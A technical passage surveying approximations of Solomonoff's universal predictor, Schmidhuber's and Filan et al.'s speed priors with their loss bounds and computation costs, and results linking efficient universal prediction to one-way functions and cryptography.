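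The argument shows that approximations aren't guaranteed to agree, but it gives little indication of how often they would disagree in practice. Two approximations can keep disagreeing only if at least one of them fails to dominate the environment that generates the data, because any approximation that dominates it converges to its probabilities.

### Whether the ideal can still guide design

Solomonoff regarded incomputability as harmless in practice, and even as a "desirable feature". He argued that no computable method can find every regularity, so any method that does must be incomputable. Continued searching will eventually bring approximations of such a method arbitrarily close to the ideal, whereas a fixed computable method has flaws that no amount of searching removes. He conceded that nobody can know how close a given approximation is, but thought "that information is rarely needed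 for practical induction". People instead need an estimate of future error, which they can get by testing a model on data not used to fit it, and good ways to search for models and compare them.

He advises finding, in the time available, the models with the largest total weight, where a model's weight combines its simplicity with its fit to the data. If a fixed set of models supplies a tenth of the full mixture's probability for the data so far, its logarithmic loss on those data is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, above the mixture's. Nobody can calculate this fraction, because the full mixture includes models not yet found, but raising the set's total weight always raises the fraction.

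Tests give weaker evidence about an approximation's error on future data. In the rare-prefix construction, the approximation predicts exactly as the ideal does until the rare prefix is complete, so no test on the earlier bits could reveal that it will fail afterwards. Error on held-back data indicates future error only if future data resemble the held-back data.

Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal offers much guidance. He notes that for any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine and a set of finite limits under which that predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's. Calling a method an approximation of the ideal therefore rules nothing out until someone chooses the machine. Every approximation also loses universal reliability, the property that made the ideal attractive. He thinks the ideal then provides little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible,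 and that designers would do better to examine the assumptions behind their methods.

Li and Teng's results partly answer this complaint. For a fixed machine and sequence length, a smaller η gives a better guarantee, so the theory provides a way to rank approximations. But in practice, much of the benefit can come from the choice of machine. Grau-Moya and colleagues increased their yield of interesting programs 137-fold by drawing them from a non-uniform distribution. They also proved that, under mild conditions, such a change is equivalent to switching to another universal machine. Both machines are equally valid under the theory, so the reason for preferring one has to come from the kind of data people want to predict.

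## Predictors that charge for running time

Speed priors are computable predictors that give a program less weight the longer it is and the longer it runs. No computable predictor can assign every sequence at least a constant fraction of the probability that each computable environment assigns it. For speed priors, on sequences of length n that a program can print quickly, this fraction shrinks only like a power of 1/n, so the bound on their total error grows logarithmically with n.

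### Schmidhuber's speed prior

Jürgen Schmidhuber defined the first speed prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) and published a separate paper on it in 2002. He reasoned that whatever produces the data probably has limited computing power. In *The New AI* (2003), he assumes that a machine generates the data deterministically and postulates that all the strings that take more than t steps to compute have a total prior probability at most proportional to 1/t. In M, by contrast, a program keeps its full weight however slowly it runs.

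The prior is based on FAST, a procedure Schmidhuber adapted from a search method by Leonid Levin. In phase i, FAST runs each program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, where |p| is the program's length in bits. In phase 100, for example, a 100-bit program runs for one step and a 90-bit program for 1,024 steps. In phase 101, both run for twice as many steps.

A program p that needs t steps to print x first does so when its allowance reaches t, which happens in phase |p| + log₂ t, rounded up. The Kt complexity of x is the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t among all programs p that print x. Adding one bit to the program's length increases this sum by 1, as does doubling its running time.

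Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so Schmidhuber gives it half the weight:

S_Fast(x) = sum over all phases i of 2^(−i) · (sum of 2^(−|p|) over the programs p that print x in phase i).

The phase in which a program p first prints x has weight about 2^(−|p|)/t. Multiplying this by the program's own factor of 2^(−|p|) gives a contribution of about 2^(−2|p|)/t, which later phases at most double.

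A program's length therefore lowers its probability in two ways, as an equivalent coin-flipping procedure shows. The procedure picks a time budget of 2^i steps with probability 2^(−i) and starts the machine. Whenever the machine reads a new input bit, the procedure flips a coin to choose the bit and halves the remaining time. A long program is improbable because more coin flips have to match its bits, and also because it needs a larger initial budget to allow for the halvings, and larger budgets are less probable.

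### A variant that counts length once

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, propose a simpler formula:

S_Kt(x) is the sum of 2^(−|p|)/t over all minimal programs p that print x, where t is the number of steps p takes to print x.

S_Kt satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate, and like S_Fast it gradually discards slow programs. Suppose a 60-bit program and a 100-bit program have both printed the n bits seen so far, the first in n³ steps and the second in n² steps. In M, the shorter program always has 2^40 times the weight of the longer one. In S_Kt the ratio is 2^40/n, so the faster program overtakes the shorter one after about a trillion bits. In S_Fast, which doubles the length penalty, this takes about 10^24 bits.

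The loss theorem applies to speed priors because it holds for any semimeasure once there is a limit on the divergence D. Take a sequence that a 100-bit program prints in n² steps. After a million bits the program has run for 10^12 steps, which adds ln(10^12), or 27.6 nats, to the limit on D. Ignoring constants, the limits are:

| Predictor | Weight of the program | Limit on D (nats) | Limit on errors (2D) |
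|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2^(−100) | 69.3 | 139 |
| S_Kt | 2^(−100) / 10^12 | 96.9 | 194 |
| S_Fast | 2^(−200) / 10^12 | 166.3 | 333 |

For a predictor that always guesses the likelier bit, the earlier halving argument lowers these limits to about 100, 140 and 240.

For each tenfold increase in n, the table's limits for the two speed priors rise by about nine errors, while the limit for M stays the same. For very slow programs, the limit guarantees nothing. If the running time doubles with every bit, the limit rises by 1.39 errors per bit, but a predictor can make at most one error per bit.

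### Random sequences

Filan and colleagues extend the bound for S_Kt to random environments μ that are estimable in polynomial time, meaning that an algorithm can compute a fraction within a constant factor of μ(x) in time polynomial in the length of x.

The running time of a program for μ is only part of the penalty, because a program that prints one particular random string must also contain that string's random choices. Filan and colleagues count the bits needed for these choices with a standard coding method, which divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each string of a given length, with widths equal to the strings' probabilities. A machine then reads its input as the binary digits of a point and prints the string whose segment contains that point. It needs at most about log₂(1/μ(x)) + 2 digits to identify x, and it finishes in polynomial time.

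In S_Kt, this input alone contributes at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial in n. Taking logarithms shows that D is at most of order log n. The informed predictor's loss L is at most n, so the excess loss is at most of order √(n log n), and the excess per prediction shrinks to zero as n grows. For example, if D is 97 nats and L is 100,000, the excess is at most about 6,400. The corresponding bound for M in a 100-bit environment is 5,404.

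In S_Fast, the doubled length penalty squares the probability, so the same input contributes only μ(x)² divided by a polynomial. The bound on D then includes the entropy of the whole sequence, which is the average of ln(1/μ(x)). For a million fair coin flips, this entropy is about 693,000 nats, and the resulting bound on errors exceeds the number of predictions. The bound is useful for deterministic sequences because their entropy is zero.

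Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast has no comparable bound for random sequences, but they left the question open, and it still appears to be. Showing that the divergence D is large wouldn't settle it, because S_Fast could still predict correctly after rescaling. For example, if S_Fast(x) were μ(x)², each flip of a fair coin would multiply the probability S_Fast assigns to the string by a quarter instead of a half. D would grow with every flip, but S_Fast would still give both bits equal weight, and rescaling would restore the correct probability of one half for each.

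A biased coin suggests that their suspicion may be right. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, squaring the probabilities turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.81 and 0.01, which rescale to a prediction of about 99% for heads. Someone who should bet on heads only when its probability is above 95% would then bet wrongly on every flip, and the excess loss would grow in proportion to n. The example doesn't prove the suspicion, because S_Fast sums over many programs and needn't follow μ(x)² closely.

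### What the predictions cost to compute

The speed priors, unlike M, have a useful bound on the weight of the programs that have yet to print x. After k phases of FAST, the remaining contributions to S_Fast total at most 2^(−k). The algorithm can stop once this bound is less than ε times the total found so far, and its relative error is then at most ε.

For S_Kt, the limit on the remainder falls much more slowly, to about 2/(k+1), because there are so many long programs and each of them might finish soon after the machine has read it. Bringing the remainder below one millionth takes 20 phases for S_Fast and about two million for S_Kt, and the work roughly doubles with each phase. The resulting upper limits on running time are:

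| Predictor | Any string | Sequences that a program prints in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| S_Fast | Exponential | Polynomial |
| S_Kt | Doubly exponential | Exponential |

The polynomial step count for S_Fast includes a very large constant factor. For a sequence with a 100-bit program, it includes a factor of 2^200, or about 10^60.

Neither speed prior can be approximated in polynomial time to within a small relative error on every string. Filan and colleagues prove this by applying the diagonal argument to fast algorithms. If such an approximation existed, its diagonal sequence would be computable in polynomial time. Both speed priors would make at most logarithmically many errors on that sequence, and would soon favour the true bit so strongly that the approximation would have to favour it too. But the sequence is constructed so that the approximation never favours the true bit, which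 is a contradiction. As with M, a predictor that succeeds on every sequence in such a class must lie outside the class. It is not known how far the upper limits in the table can be lowered.

Filan and colleagues also show that approximating S_Kt to within a factor of 1 ± ε raises D by at most −ln(1−ε), or 0.11 nats for ε = 0.1. This requirement limits the error on every string, so it is stricter than the small average gap that Li and Teng study.

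The loss theorem also requires the approximate values to form a semimeasure, which the definition of an approximation doesn't guarantee. Suppose 52% of a coin's flips are 1s, and the approximation is always 10% too low for strings that end in 1 and 10% too high for strings that end in 0. Every value is within 10% of S_Kt, but the predictor would eventually guess 0 almost every time and make errors on 52% of the flips instead of 48%. Running the same number of phases for all strings up to a planned length avoids this problem, because the partial sums then form a semimeasure. With enough phases for the least probable of those strings, the bound holds up to that length.

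### Fixing the budget in advance

Vladimir Vovk took a different approach in 1989, which Filan and colleagues compare with S_Kt. He limits in advance how many bits of its program an environment may use for a string of length n and how many steps it may take. If the first limit is logarithmic, the second is polynomial, and both are easy to compute, a single polynomial-time predictor succeeds on every environment within them. This is consistent with the diagonal argument because the predictor's own diagonal sequence must exceed the limits. However, someone has to choose the polynomial, and the predictor may fail on environments that need a larger one. S_Kt covers all polynomials at once but takes far longer to compute.

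Ebtekar and colleagues describe a time-limited approximation of Solomonoff's predictor that competes with every short, fast prediction program, or expert. Its running time exceeds an expert's by a factor exponential in that expert's length. If the factor is 2 to the power of that length, it is about 10^30 for a 100-bit expert.

### Efficient prediction and cryptography

These running times probably don't just reflect the crude method of trying every program, because a fast universal predictor would break most of modern cryptography, which relies on one-way functions. These are easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert them on more than a tiny share of inputs. Cryptographers can use any one-way function to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret key into a long stream of bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from coin flips.

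The stream looks random but comes from a short, fast program. If the generator and its key together take up 1,000 bits, a predictor based on S_Kt makes at most about 1,000 errors, plus the logarithm of the running time. An efficient predictor with the same guarantee would eventually predict almost every bit correctly, which would distinguish the stream from coin flips.

Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, prove a formal version of this for a task they call extrapolation. A randomised program of s bits produces m blocks of n bits each within t steps. The predictor is given the blocks so far and must produce a next block so that, in all but a fraction δ of cases, no event's probability differs from its true value by more than ε. If an algorithm could do this in polynomial time, one-way functions would not exist.

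Conversely, Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin began studying in 1990 how to sample likely continuations of a string if one-way functions don't exist. The version that Goldberg and colleagues use assumes there are no one-way functions of a broader kind, which may depend on an extra public string. They consider it unresolved exactly how their extrapolation task relates to standard cryptographic assumptions.

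**Prediction from estimates of complexity.** Goldberg and colleagues present a recent theorem on efficient extrapolation. Suppose a fast randomised algorithm can distinguish strings that have a short program running within a given time from strings that have no comparably short program. Then extrapolation is possible in time polynomial in n, m, s, t, 1/ε and 1/δ, provided the sequence has at least about n²s/(ε⁶δ⁵) blocks. Solomonoff's method, which has no time limit, needs only about s/(ε²δ). For a 1,000-bit source (s = 1,000), one-bit blocks (n = 1) and ε = δ = 0.1, the efficient method needs 10^14 blocks and Solomonoff's needs a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Whether an efficient method could work with the smaller number is an open problem.

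The main difficulty is that the time needed to sample a continuation grows exponentially with the string's computational depth. Computational depth is roughly the number of bits by which the string's description shrinks when programs may run without a time limit. For some sources, the whole observed sequence can have a depth proportional to s.

The proof avoids this by dividing the sequence into long sections. Programs may read all earlier sections as free input, and the sampler only has to match the observed part of the current section. Under the theorem's assumption, the depths of all the sections add up to little more than s plus a logarithmic term for each section. Most sections of a long enough sequence are therefore shallow, and sampling from them takes polynomial time.

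If one-way functions exist, the theorem's assumption is false, because efficient extrapolation would invert them. Most cryptographers expect they do, so the theorem is better evidence of how prediction relates to compression than of a practical route to universal prediction.

**Learning from simulated data.** *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) avoids the obstacle by requiring the learner to predict only the labels of data points. An unknown process generates the points within a known polynomial time limit, and a fixed rule labels each one 0 or 1. The rule must belong to a known class of VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The learner can also call on a procedure that finds a rule in the class consistent with any given labelled examples, if one exists.

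One can construct a universal distribution that dominates every process that can be sampled within a time limit, meaning that it gives each sequence at least a constant fraction of the probability that the process gives it. That fraction depends on K, the length in bits of the shortest program that samples the process in time, and it doesn't shrink as the data accumulate. Drawing a complete sequence from this distribution takes only polynomial time, since one can pick a random program and run it up to the time limit. Continuing a sequence that has already begun is computationally hard if one-way functions exist, but a learner that uses this distribution can avoid doing so by drawing only complete sequences.

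The learner draws complete sequences and uses them to build a finite list of candidate rules, so that every rule in the class nearly matches some candidate on simulated data. By dominance, two rules that rarely disagree on simulated data disagree at most a constant factor more often on real data. The learner then weights the candidates by how well they have predicted the labels so far.

For a fixed d, this takes time polynomial in the number of data points T and in the time limit. The expected number of errors is at most of order d·log T + d·K²·2^K, so the share of wrong predictions falls to zero for any fixed process. But for a 100-bit process (K = 100), K²·2^K is about 10^34, and the bound is useless until there are more data points than that. Voitovych and colleagues note that an algorithm whose running time is exponential in T could replace K²·2^K with a term proportional to K.
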